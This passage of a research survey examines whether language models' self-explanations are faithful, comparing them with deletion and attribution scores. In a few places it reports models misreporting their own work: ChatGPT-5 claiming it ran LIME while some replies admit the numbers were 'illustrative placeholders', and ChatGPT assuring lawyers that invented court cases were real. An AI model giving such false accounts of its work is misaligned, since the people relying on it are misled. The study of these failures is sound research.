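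Comparing against a random baseline also changed many verdicts on comprehensiveness. In 53 of 120 tests of models' written reasoning, the raw ERASER-style score and the win rate led to different verdicts. In 49 of those 53, the raw score looked good but the win rate did not. On one set of questions, Llama-70B had a raw score of 0.95, but the chosen reasoning steps beat only 19% of random selections.

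The sufficiency test used for the 56 combinations is demanding, because the model sees text with 80% of its tokens deleted or replaced. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing one sentence from an otherwise complete prompt. Basu and Chakraborty also tested LIME, which computes its attributions from deletions, on the older model BERT. LIME had the best sufficiency on short film reviews, at 0.617, but scored only 0.182 on long ones, where gradients scored 0.519. This is further evidence that deletion-based attributions do not always score best on deletion-based tests.

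### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

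The theorem concerns how a model responds when one feature changes slightly. Someone might want to know whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, any test that uses only the attribution scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the worst-case probability of ruling it out when the model does not. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, which reaches the limit, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

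The proof works because these scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. Changing the model's behaviour closer to the baseline can produce any score, even if its behaviour near the input stays the same. For instance, let f(x) = x² − x, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The output is 0 at both points, so any complete attribution gives x a score of 0. x gets the same score in a model that always outputs 0, even though the first model's output rises with x near x = 1.

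Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used language models, and removing a word is a much larger change than the changes studied in these experiments. The theorem limits what scores can guarantee, but it doesn't show how often they mislead in practice.

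Leave-one-out scores do not always add up to the total effect, so the method is not complete and the theorem does not apply to it. But a deletion score does not show how a model responds to small changes either. In the x² − x example, the deletion score is also 0.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can avoid the problem. These findings support deleting the patient's account of chest pain and the nurse's note together.

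The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to one feature, an experimenter can try n random values of it and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount, ε. Such a test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the feature can move and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

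A narrow question therefore needs far fewer runs than a broad one. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient had chest pain, a doctor can test that claim directly by running the model with and without the mentions of chest pain, rather than computing a score for every word in the record.

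## Why a deletion result can check a self-explanation, and when it cannot

Suppose the doctor deletes every mention of chest pain from the record and the model still diagnoses angina. This counts against the model's explanation only if three premises hold:

1. "I diagnosed angina because of the chest pain" implies that the diagnosis would probably have been different without it.
2. Deletion measures whether the diagnosis would have been different.
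3. The measurement does not rely on the model's account of itself.

### Dependence and internal use

An outcome can have two causes, each enough to produce it alone. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house fire that either burning grease or lightning could have started. If someone went back in time and prevented one of them, and the house burned down anyway, the prevented cause could still have played a part in the original fire.

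Similarly, if the record also contains an abnormal ECG that is enough for the diagnosis, deleting the chest pain may not change the answer even though the model used it. "Because of the chest pain" can therefore mean that the answer would have been different without the chest pain (dependence), or that the chest pain contributed to the computation that produced the answer (internal use). Deletion measures dependence, as does the rule Zhou and colleagues use to label a unit influential.

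If deleting the mentions of chest pain changes the diagnosis, and controls rule out damage to the text as the cause, the model must have used those mentions in some way. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model may have used them or ignored them.

People who act on a single answer usually need to know whether it depends on a particular part of the input. Zhou and colleagues consider a user who suggests an answer and gets the same answer back. The model's agreement is independent support for the suggestion if the model would have given that answer anyway; otherwise it adds no evidence. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a colleague entered the chest pain in the wrong patient's record needs to know whether the diagnosis still stands without it.

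An auditor may want to know whether a model internally uses ethnicity in loan decisions. Deleting ethnicity may not change the refusal of an applicant with a very low income, because the low income is enough for a refusal, but ethnicity could decide the outcome for a borderline applicant. The auditor should therefore delete it from many applications, including borderline ones, and record changes in log-probability as well as changed decisions.

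An experimenter can avoid some of the ambiguity by asking the model about a specific edit. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-ended explanations from counterfactual claims, which state that a particular edit to the prompt would change a specific behaviour. It uses only the measured effects of the edits as evaluation labels, because open-ended explanations are often compelling but partly wrong.

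### Explanations that name a concept

Some explanations cite a property that no single unit carries, such as a review's sarcasm. Deleting one word leaves the sarcasm in place, and deleting every sentence that contributes to it removes most of the review. To test such an explanation, the experimenter has to rewrite the review so that it loses the sarcasm but keeps the rest of its content.

Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent proposes and tests such edits. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The agent hypothesized that the parameter names had caused the error. Deleting them would break the code, so the agent renamed them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30.

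A rewrite can change several things at once, so Karvonen and colleagues use model judges to filter out confounded edits. They also filter out unstable behaviour, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. An edit counts as changing a behaviour if it shifts the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is 15 points or less. Edits in between get no label.

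Deletion cannot directly test an explanation that cites something the model learned in training. In one case, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. The agent attributed this to a strong default of plotting sine waves in MATLAB, which is not in the prompt and so cannot be deleted from it. As evidence, the agent cited the same behavior on other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

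### Controls to run first

Missing information is only one possible reason for a change in the answer. Five controls help to identify the others.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a hint that reliably changes the answer, then scores every unit | The hint does not score highest |
| Irrelevant filler | Deletes unrelated text of about the same length | The answer changes as much as it does without the chest pain |
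| Repeated sampling | Generates several answers to both the full and the altered prompt | Answers to the full prompt already differ from one another |
| Second removal method | Replaces the unit instead of cutting it out | The two methods give different results |
| Joint removal | Deletes all units with similar content together | The answer changes, although no single deletion changed it |

Joint removal detects redundancy, which also occurs inside a language model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes how the model attends to the same information at several tokens, so it can recover that information from one position after it is removed at another.

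Repeated sampling seems to work reasonably well for short answers. Annotators examined 100 cases where a model trained by Zhou and colleagues gave a self-explanation that disagreed with the deletion label, and they questioned the label in only 8.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed the planted hint into a systematic test of attribution methods. They inserted artificial tokens into real texts and made the label depend on them. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token affected the label only if a second token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

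Classifiers trained on these texts scored at least 99.7% on new texts with the shortcut, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The first group was therefore relying on the shortcut, so a good attribution should rank the shortcut's tokens highest.

The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, for a BERT classifier on long film reviews. LIME, which fits a linear model to the results of random deletions, replaced tokens with either BERT's unknown-word token or its mask token.

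| Planted shortcut | LIME, 100 copies, unknown-word token | LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | LIME, 3,000 copies, mask token | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Token in context | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Ordered pair | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Finding a one-token shortcut is weak evidence that a method can find a two-token one. Using too few copies can also hide a real cause. Cutting tokens out worked worst on average. The unknown-word token usually worked better than the mask token, and Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, during its training on the task.

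Gradients scored higher than LIME on BERT. On an LSTM, an older type of network, the same gradient method scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on two-token shortcuts, while LIME with 3,000 copies scored 0.66 to 0.85. These results are for small classifiers, and Bastings and colleagues did not test leave-one-out, so an experimenter still has to test the chosen method on the model being studied.

An outsider cannot retrain a commercial chatbot to use a planted shortcut, but can plant a hint in the prompt instead. It makes sense to try a hint split across two sentences, such as one saying that the professor agrees with the student and another giving the student's answer. This tests the choice of units, the output measure and the number of samples. It cannot show whether "because" in the chatbot's explanation meant that the answer depended on the hint or that the chatbot used the hint internally.

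A removal measure can also give the wrong result in a case where the right one is known. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models that a separate criterion had already ranked by faithfulness. One measure, which blocked part of the model's attention and recorded how much its answer shifted, clearly distinguished the two models but rated the less faithful one as more faithful.

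### Stability under small edits

Correcting a typo can change which unit has the highest deletion score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured how often this happens with leave-one-out. They identified the highest-scoring word in each text, edited the text (for example, by adding typos, deleting words or translating it into German and back), and identified the highest-scoring word again. The flip rate is the share of texts for which that word changed.

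Across 64,800 cases, the average flip rate was 0.470 for BERT and RoBERTa, and 0.125 for four generative models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 70B, had the lowest rate, at 0.083. The type of edit also had a large effect on the flip rate.

| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
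| Synonyms or translation and back | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 |

The rates changed little when Zhang and colleagues counted only texts whose predicted label stayed the same, at 0.471 for BERT and 0.075 for Llama 70B. So a model can keep its answer while the apparent reason for it changes.

The low rates for generative models are encouraging, but some of the contrast may come from how Zhang and colleagues counted flips. Their printed formula compares the top-ranked word's position in the text, so deleting an earlier word could count as a flip even if the same word still ranked highest. They also break ties by picking the leftmost word, so if a model is so certain that deleting any word changes nothing, the first word could rank highest every time and make the ranking look stable. The generative models were also much larger than BERT and RoBERTa, so the study cannot separate the effects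 of size and architecture.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. Instability is more informative. If deleting the chest pain no longer affects the model's output after someone fixes a typo elsewhere in the record, the original score is a poor basis for judging whether the model's explanation is true.

### Testing the tests

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) asked whether existing tests can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. They made two versions of a model give the same answer for different reasons. For "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version had the false information that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first. For that version, a good test should score this explanation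 higher than one that calls her a lawyer.

They applied seven tests to two models on four tasks and measured how often each test preferred the faithful explanation. Chance is 0.50, and no test beat it on every task and model. Replacing the model's written reasoning with filler scored 0.824 for Qwen on fact-checking but only 0.280 for Gemma. Paraphrasing the reasoning was the most reliable test, scoring significantly above 0.50 in five of eight comparisons. On questions that needed several reasoning steps, no test was significantly better than chance.

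Tests with a yes-or-no result did far worse than graded ones. The yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008 for Qwen on fact-checking, while the graded version scored 0.824. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, because the formula gives no credit when both explanations get the same result. A score near zero therefore does not mean that a test rates unfaithful explanations above faithful ones, but the gap still suggests that recording the change in log-probability is better than recording only whether the answer changed.

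The benchmark has weaknesses. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. On a task about capital cities, the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the altered models than the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs, so the false facts may not have affected the models as intended. None of the seven tests simply deletes an input unit that an explanation names, so the results are only indirect evidence about that check.

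### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, or how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. The tests alter inputs and compare outputs without examining the process that produces an answer. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree.

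They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored close to 0% or 100% on most tests of its written reasoning, because it rarely changed its answer in response to an edit.

The disagreement between tests is weak evidence for the argument. One test adds a misleading suggestion to the prompt, while another cuts the model's reasoning short. They check different claims, so their results should differ.

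The distinction between internal processes and outputs is a more serious problem, but how much it matters depends on the claim being checked. "I would not have diagnosed angina without the chest pain" is a claim about inputs and outputs. Running the model without the chest pain tests that claim directly, rather than comparing it with something else the model wrote about itself. Karvonen and colleagues treat explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation. Deletion cannot confirm a claim about the order of steps, such as "I first ruled out a muscle strain and then considered the heart", because two models with different internal processes could respond identically to every deletion.

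*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests models that write an intermediate result, from which a fixed rule determines the correct decision. If a model's decision matches that result, the model is self-consistent, but it could still have reached the decision directly from the input. The stricter test therefore also changes the intermediate result and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. Deletion is a similar intervention because it removes the factor that the explanation names.

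Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this by finding internal concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning. It then removes those concepts while the model answers directly and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Redundancy can make the results of this internal removal test misleading too. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single internal unit had almost no effect on the model's predictions, because other units carried the same feature.

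Reading a model's internal state without changing it may be even less useful for finding out what the model's behaviour depends on. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading internal states, and none improved its predictions of which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. One of the tools, which describes internal states in ordinary language, explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines this type of tool and argues that its descriptions also need checking against what the model does under intervention.

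Deletion is therefore independent enough of the model's account to check a claim about what its output depends on, as long as the output measure f is also independent of that account. If the experimenter uses the model's written confidence as f, the test compares one self-report with another, and agreement between them is much weaker evidence for the claim.

### Sarkar's objection to self-explanations

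Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's self-explanations are not explanations. Like Herrewijnen and colleagues, he holds that a model explains an answer without access to how it produced that answer, and he concludes that it cannot report on the weights or activations involved. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to explain. He thinks asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt does not help, although each request can affect the other's output.

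Sarkar illustrates the danger with a group of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real. Sarkar recommends that a model asked to explain itself should first say that it cannot, and then give arguments for and against its answer.

His claim about access is too strong for current language models. When a model explains its answer later in the same conversation, it computes the explanation using internal values for the earlier tokens, including values that helped produce the answer. This does not show that the model can describe those values correctly. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than another model's do, which is some evidence of self-knowledge.

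Sarkar's argument is also about where a statement comes from, which does not determine whether it is true. A model could correctly infer from the record alone that its diagnosis depended on the chest pain, without any access to its earlier computation. He counts LIME and SHAP as true explanations, even though both can work from inputs and outputs alone. If their scores can explain an answer without describing the internal computation, a self-explanation that deletion confirms can at least be correct about which inputs the answer depended on. His objection is a good reason to check a self-explanation before trusting it.

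### Human highlights and prediction by a reader

Comparing a self-explanation with human highlights tests only its plausibility. When the two differ, deletion can help. If people highlight "superb" but the model cites "Spielberg", deleting each word separately tests which one the label depended on.

Another standard for a self-explanation is whether it helps a reader predict the model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues use this standard and found that self-explanations improved predictions for every model they tested. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures the improvement in two phases. A reader first sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question. The reader then predicts again with the explanation, and any improvement counts in the explanation's favour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model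 Behavior?* (2026) uses the same design with both people and language models as readers.

This standard suits explanations that state a general principle, such as a preference for avoiding active harm, which may apply to many cases and not correspond to any particular unit. However, the result depends on the reader, because a weak reader may miss what a faithful explanation implies and a strong one may predict well without any explanation. When a self-explanation names the chest pain as decisive, the prediction is already explicit, so the doctor can test it without a reader by deleting the mention of chest pain.

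## Comparing the model's stated importance scores with deletion scores

The doctor could ask the model to score the importance of every finding in the record, instead of testing one claim about chest pain. The model might write 0.9 for the chest pain, 0.6 for the patient's age and 0.1 for an old knee operation. The doctor can then delete each finding in turn to get a second list of scores, and measure how closely the two lists agree.

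### Getting two comparable lists

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model for its answer, along with either a score for every unit or a short list of the most important units.
2. Compute deletion scores for that answer, changing nothing else in the prompt.
3. Match the units and the signs in the two lists.
4. Measure the agreement.

Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an importance score for every word. They worried that this request was so unnatural that the scores would be less faithful, so they also asked for only the top few words, about one in five. A short list is closer to how models explain themselves unprompted, but it doesn't rank the words it leaves out.

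The model can state its importance scores before or after its answer. If it states them first, deleting a word from the input can change the stated scores, which can then change the answer. The deletion score includes this indirect effect, as it should, because the stated scores were part of how the model reached its answer.

Step 2 requires the same prompt in the deletion runs, because changing the prompt in effect changes the model. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the request for an explanation in every run and ignored the explanations that ChatGPT wrote for the shortened reviews. If they had used a plain classification prompt for the deletion runs, any disagreement between the lists could have come from the difference in prompts. Changing the prompt can have a large effect, as it did when ChatGPT had to list the top words first and its accuracy on the reviews fell from 92% to 80%.

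Asking for the explanation in a follow-up message avoids much of this trouble. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had the model answer with only a label, then asked it for the most important phrases. The answer cannot depend on a message that comes later, so researchers can compute deletion scores using the original prompt alone.

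If the model names a whole phrase, such as "Alas, these are only hints", the experimenter has to delete the whole phrase so that both scores cover the same words. The signs also have to match. In Huang and colleagues' prompts, −1 stood for negative sentiment and 1 for positive. ChatGPT classed a review as negative and gave "coma" a score of −0.7, because the film's star spends all of it in a coma. If deleting "coma" makes the answer "negative" less likely, its deletion score for that answer is positive, so the experimenter has to reverse the signs in one list before comparing the two. ChatGPT may also have used the scale inconsistently. In "this wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", it gave "conflicted" −0.5 when the scores came first and 0.8 when the answer came first.

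### Measuring agreement

Suppose a model classes the invented review "Superb acting rescues a script" as positive, with these scores:

| Word | Deletion score | Stated score | Deletion rank | Stated rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rescues | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| acting | 0.10 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| script | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
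| a | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The two kinds of score are on different scales, so subtracting 0.40 from 0.9 would be meaningless. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.70

Here d is the difference in rank and n is the number of words. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Kendall's tau compares the words in pairs. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order in both lists and two are in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Pearson's correlation, which also uses the sizes of the scores, is 0.64.

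Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring units that the two lists have in common. The top two words are "superb" and "rescues" by deletion, but "superb" and "acting" by the model's own scores, so the overlap is one half. Top-k overlap is the natural measure when the model lists only its most important words. It also shows the practical problem more clearly than a correlation of 0.70, because someone who read only the model's top two words would miss "rescues".

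With so few words, both results are close to what chance would produce. A random order would reach a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, and two words picked at random would overlap with the top two by 0.4 on average. An experimenter therefore needs many texts and should report the results that random scores would give on them.

### ChatGPT's scores for film reviews

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's stated scores with scores from leave-one-out and LIME on 100 sentences from film reviews. The table gives the results of three deletion tests. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better because they report it as a loss.

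| Prompt order | Source of scores | Comprehensiveness | Loss in sufficiency | Answers changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Answer first | Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Answer first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Answer first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

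No method was clearly best. ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's, although LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies and about 20 minutes for each sentence. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that self-explanations could be a substitute for LIME that takes less computation. But the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered.

The deletion scores were too coarse to show that ChatGPT's stated importance scores were unfaithful, even though the two disagreed. The deletion scores were calculated from the confidence ChatGPT wrote down, which it rounded to numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. They were zero for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT gave its importance scores before its answer, and for 54.5% when it answered first. The sentences averaged 18 words, so about three words per sentence had a nonzero deletion score in the first case and eight in the second.

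ChatGPT's confidence was 0.90 for the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". It was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. Deleting "One" then lowered it to 0.50.

Ties like these make rank correlations unreliable. Suppose rounding had turned the last four deletion scores in the five-word example into zeros. If a program breaks such ties at random, the rank correlation can be anywhere from 0 to 1, even though the model's stated scores stay the same.

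Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this happened. They correlated each method's scores with the change in confidence after deleting each word. Leave-one-out scores are those changes, so their correlation should have been 1. It was 0.00 in one prompt order and −0.02 in the other, which they attribute to random tie-breaking. This test therefore cannot show that ChatGPT's scores are wrong. For the same reason, the similar results on the other tests are weak evidence that its scores are as good as LIME's.

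Log-probabilities would remove most of these ties. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.93 to 0.91, ChatGPT might write 0.9 both times, but the log-probability falls by 0.02. The experimenter can then rank the words, although differences this small may only reflect grammar broken by the deletion. It makes sense to count words as tied if their deletion scores are no higher than those of irrelevant text, and to give them their average rank rather than a random order.

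Deleting the top-ranked word changed 7% to 18% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with about 25% for a RoBERTa classifier in earlier work. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT inferred the missing words or treated the gaps as typing errors. Measuring the effects of deletions more finely does not make a model more sensitive to them.

The stated scores also have ties. ChatGPT used an average of 2.7 different values per sentence when it gave the scores before the answer, and 5.7 when it gave the answer first. Giving it examples with finer numbers did not help much. It copied some of the numbers, such as a score of 0.825 for "great", so its scores may reflect the examples more than its own use of the word.

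### Agreement with gradients and with people

Randl and colleagues thought Huang and colleagues' sample might have been too small to distinguish between the methods. In their own study, they tested Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on 200 food recall titles and 200 film review excerpts. They compared the phrases each model named with gradient and attention attributions, not with deletion scores, so the results are only indirect evidence about agreement with deletion.

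On the food recalls, the named phrases correlated positively with gradient scores for all three models, and with scores from a method that combines attention and gradients for Llama only. On the film reviews, they did not correlate with any of the attributions. One or two words, such as "salmonella", usually indicate why a food was recalled, whereas the sentiment of a review is spread over the whole text.

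Randl and colleagues also masked tokens in order of importance, a fifth of the text at a time, and recorded when the label changed. The gradient and attention methods had no advantage over the self-explanations in this test. Some gradient and attention methods also tend to give high scores to punctuation, so a low correlation with them is not strong evidence against a self-explanation. The test was limited because Gemma 2B classed every fully masked recall title as "biological". That was already its label for 30% of the titles, so masking everything could not change the label for those.

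The models' phrases matched the phrases people marked more closely than the computed attributions did, and the phrases people marked also did well in the masking test. Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations pass because they imitate human judgement. If "salmonella" determines the label for people and models alike, a model can name it correctly without any knowledge of its own processing. Such an explanation can be true, but these texts are a poor test of self-knowledge. A better test uses texts where the answer depends on something a person would not expect, such as a planted hint.

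They also asked each model to change its label for the text by making as few edits as possible. For the film reviews, this worked in 94% to 95% of cases for the two larger models and 39% for Gemma 2B. For the food recalls, it worked in only 11% to 41%. Llama often found the right word, "salmonella", but replaced it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the label stayed the same. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that larger models were substantially more likely to write edits that changed their own predictions. Such edits are easy to check by running the model once more to see whether the label changes.

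### Stated directions in credit decisions

A model can also state only the direction of a feature's effect. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether each of 21 features, such as income, would affect a loan application positively, negatively or not at all. It compared the replies with SHAP values for 250 loans from LendingClub, computed from the repayment probability that the model wrote. Each loan took about 440 model calls.

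In all three models' self-explanations, the debt-to-income ratio had a negative effect. The SHAP values matched this for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma they showed that a high ratio appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. For the lender's own risk grade, the stated direction of the effect matched the SHAP values for all three models.

This study breaks the same-prompt rule, because the question about directions came in a separate prompt that contained no loan. Gemma may have described what it has learned about lending in general rather than how it used the ratio in these decisions. The question also left unclear whether "negatively" referred to a high value of the feature. A closer test would compare each loan's SHAP values with the explanation the model wrote alongside its probability for that loan.

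The overall finding is also unclear. The abstract says that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, while the analysis says they "often align", and neither gives a rate of agreement. The detailed comparison covers only two features.

Even so, the study shows why a model's stated importance scores have to be compared with its own behaviour instead of the facts about lending. A conventional classifier trained on the loans associated higher interest rates with a better chance of repayment, while all three language models did the opposite. A language model that said a high rate counted against the borrower would therefore be describing its own behaviour correctly, even if the loan data suggest otherwise.

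### Stated scores from newer models

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. The models scored the importance of either whole attributes, such as the camera's model name, or single words. Across ten datasets, the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of these attributes or words, highest-scoring first, and measured the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed matches against false ones. They plotted F1 against the share removed and reported the area under the curve. A smaller area is better because it means that F1 fell quickly when the top-scoring attributes or words were removed.

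The models' own scores gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32 for attributes and 0.13 to 0.31 for words. The areas stayed below 0.1 for two methods that alter the records and observe the model's decisions: LEMON, which adapts LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from a third record until the decision changes. The advantage was statistically significant in every comparison and ranged from 0.048 to 0.247.

This is better evidence against stated scores than the ChatGPT results, because the models are newer and the test distinguishes between the methods. But removal tests favour methods that alter the input. F1 also measures agreement with the correct answers rather than with the model's own. If the model wrongly matches two cameras, deleting the attribute that misled it could correct the decision and raise F1. The test would then penalise an explanation that correctly named that attribute.

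The stated scores also depended on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared a plain request with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that included ten worked examples. Kendall's tau between the rankings was often in the range of 0 to 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. They had turned off random sampling, so it was not the main cause of these differences.

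They treat this instability as a reason for distrust. The same-prompt rule suggests a more charitable explanation, that a model may really depend on different attributes when it reasons first than when it answers immediately. Computing deletion scores under each prompt could show whether it does. If the deletion scores stay the same while the stated scores change, at least some of the stated scores must be wrong.

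Similar caution applies to the weak agreement between attribute scores and the averaged scores of their words, which often had a Kendall's tau close to zero. For CERTA's scores, the same comparison gave an average tau of only 0.15 to 0.35, depending on the model. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from changing the unit, which is another reason to delete the same units that the model scored.

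Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had computed their scores, and examined 20 replies from each:

- Claude described a rule of thumb that gave positive scores to attributes on which the records differed and negative scores to those on which they matched. It added that it had not run LIME.
- ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, but several replies admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders".
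- Llama described a different method from one record to the next, including word similarity and default scores of zero.

Teofili and colleagues see the lack of a proper procedure as a root cause of the unreliable scores. The replies don't support so strong a claim, because they are self-explanations too, and a model could give accurate scores without being able to describe how it produced them. The replies do show that a formula in a model's reply is not evidence that the model carried out the calculation.

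Stated scores can still save computation. The hybrid method ELLMER collects the units that a model scores highly under several prompts and runs a method such as CERTA on those units alone. Its areas were within about 0.01 of CERTA's on average, and the hybrid methods used ten to a hundred times fewer tokens than the full methods. The hybrid approach is useful for explaining a decision but not for checking a self-explanation, because it would never test an influential unit that the model had not scored highly.

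### Attributions and self-explanations as aids to prediction

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares the two kinds of explanation by how much each helps a reader, GPT-5-mini, predict a model's answers. The explanations came from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered 1,204 questions about encyclopedia passages. MExGen produced the attributions, and a template turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

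| Explanation given to GPT-5-mini | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and token | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's explanation written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Sentences chosen by attribution were more useful for predicting the models than the explanations the models gave afterward, but less useful than their reasoning. Much of the information the reasoning added was about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions about Llama, but it also raised it by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other two models.

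These gains do not measure whether a self-explanation agrees with an attribution. They also depend on more than whether the explanation is true, because rewriting an attribution as fluent prose removed most of its benefit even though the evidence was the same. A high deletion score for a token can be accurate and still give a reader too little context to predict anything.

### CC-SHAP

A model does not have to state any scores for an experimenter to compare its answer with its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank developed CC-SHAP, which measures whether the same parts of the input contribute to both. The method first estimates φ(j, t), the Shapley value of input token j for output token t. It then divides each value by the total size of all the values for that output token:

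r(j, t) = φ(j, t) / Σᵢ |φ(i, t)|

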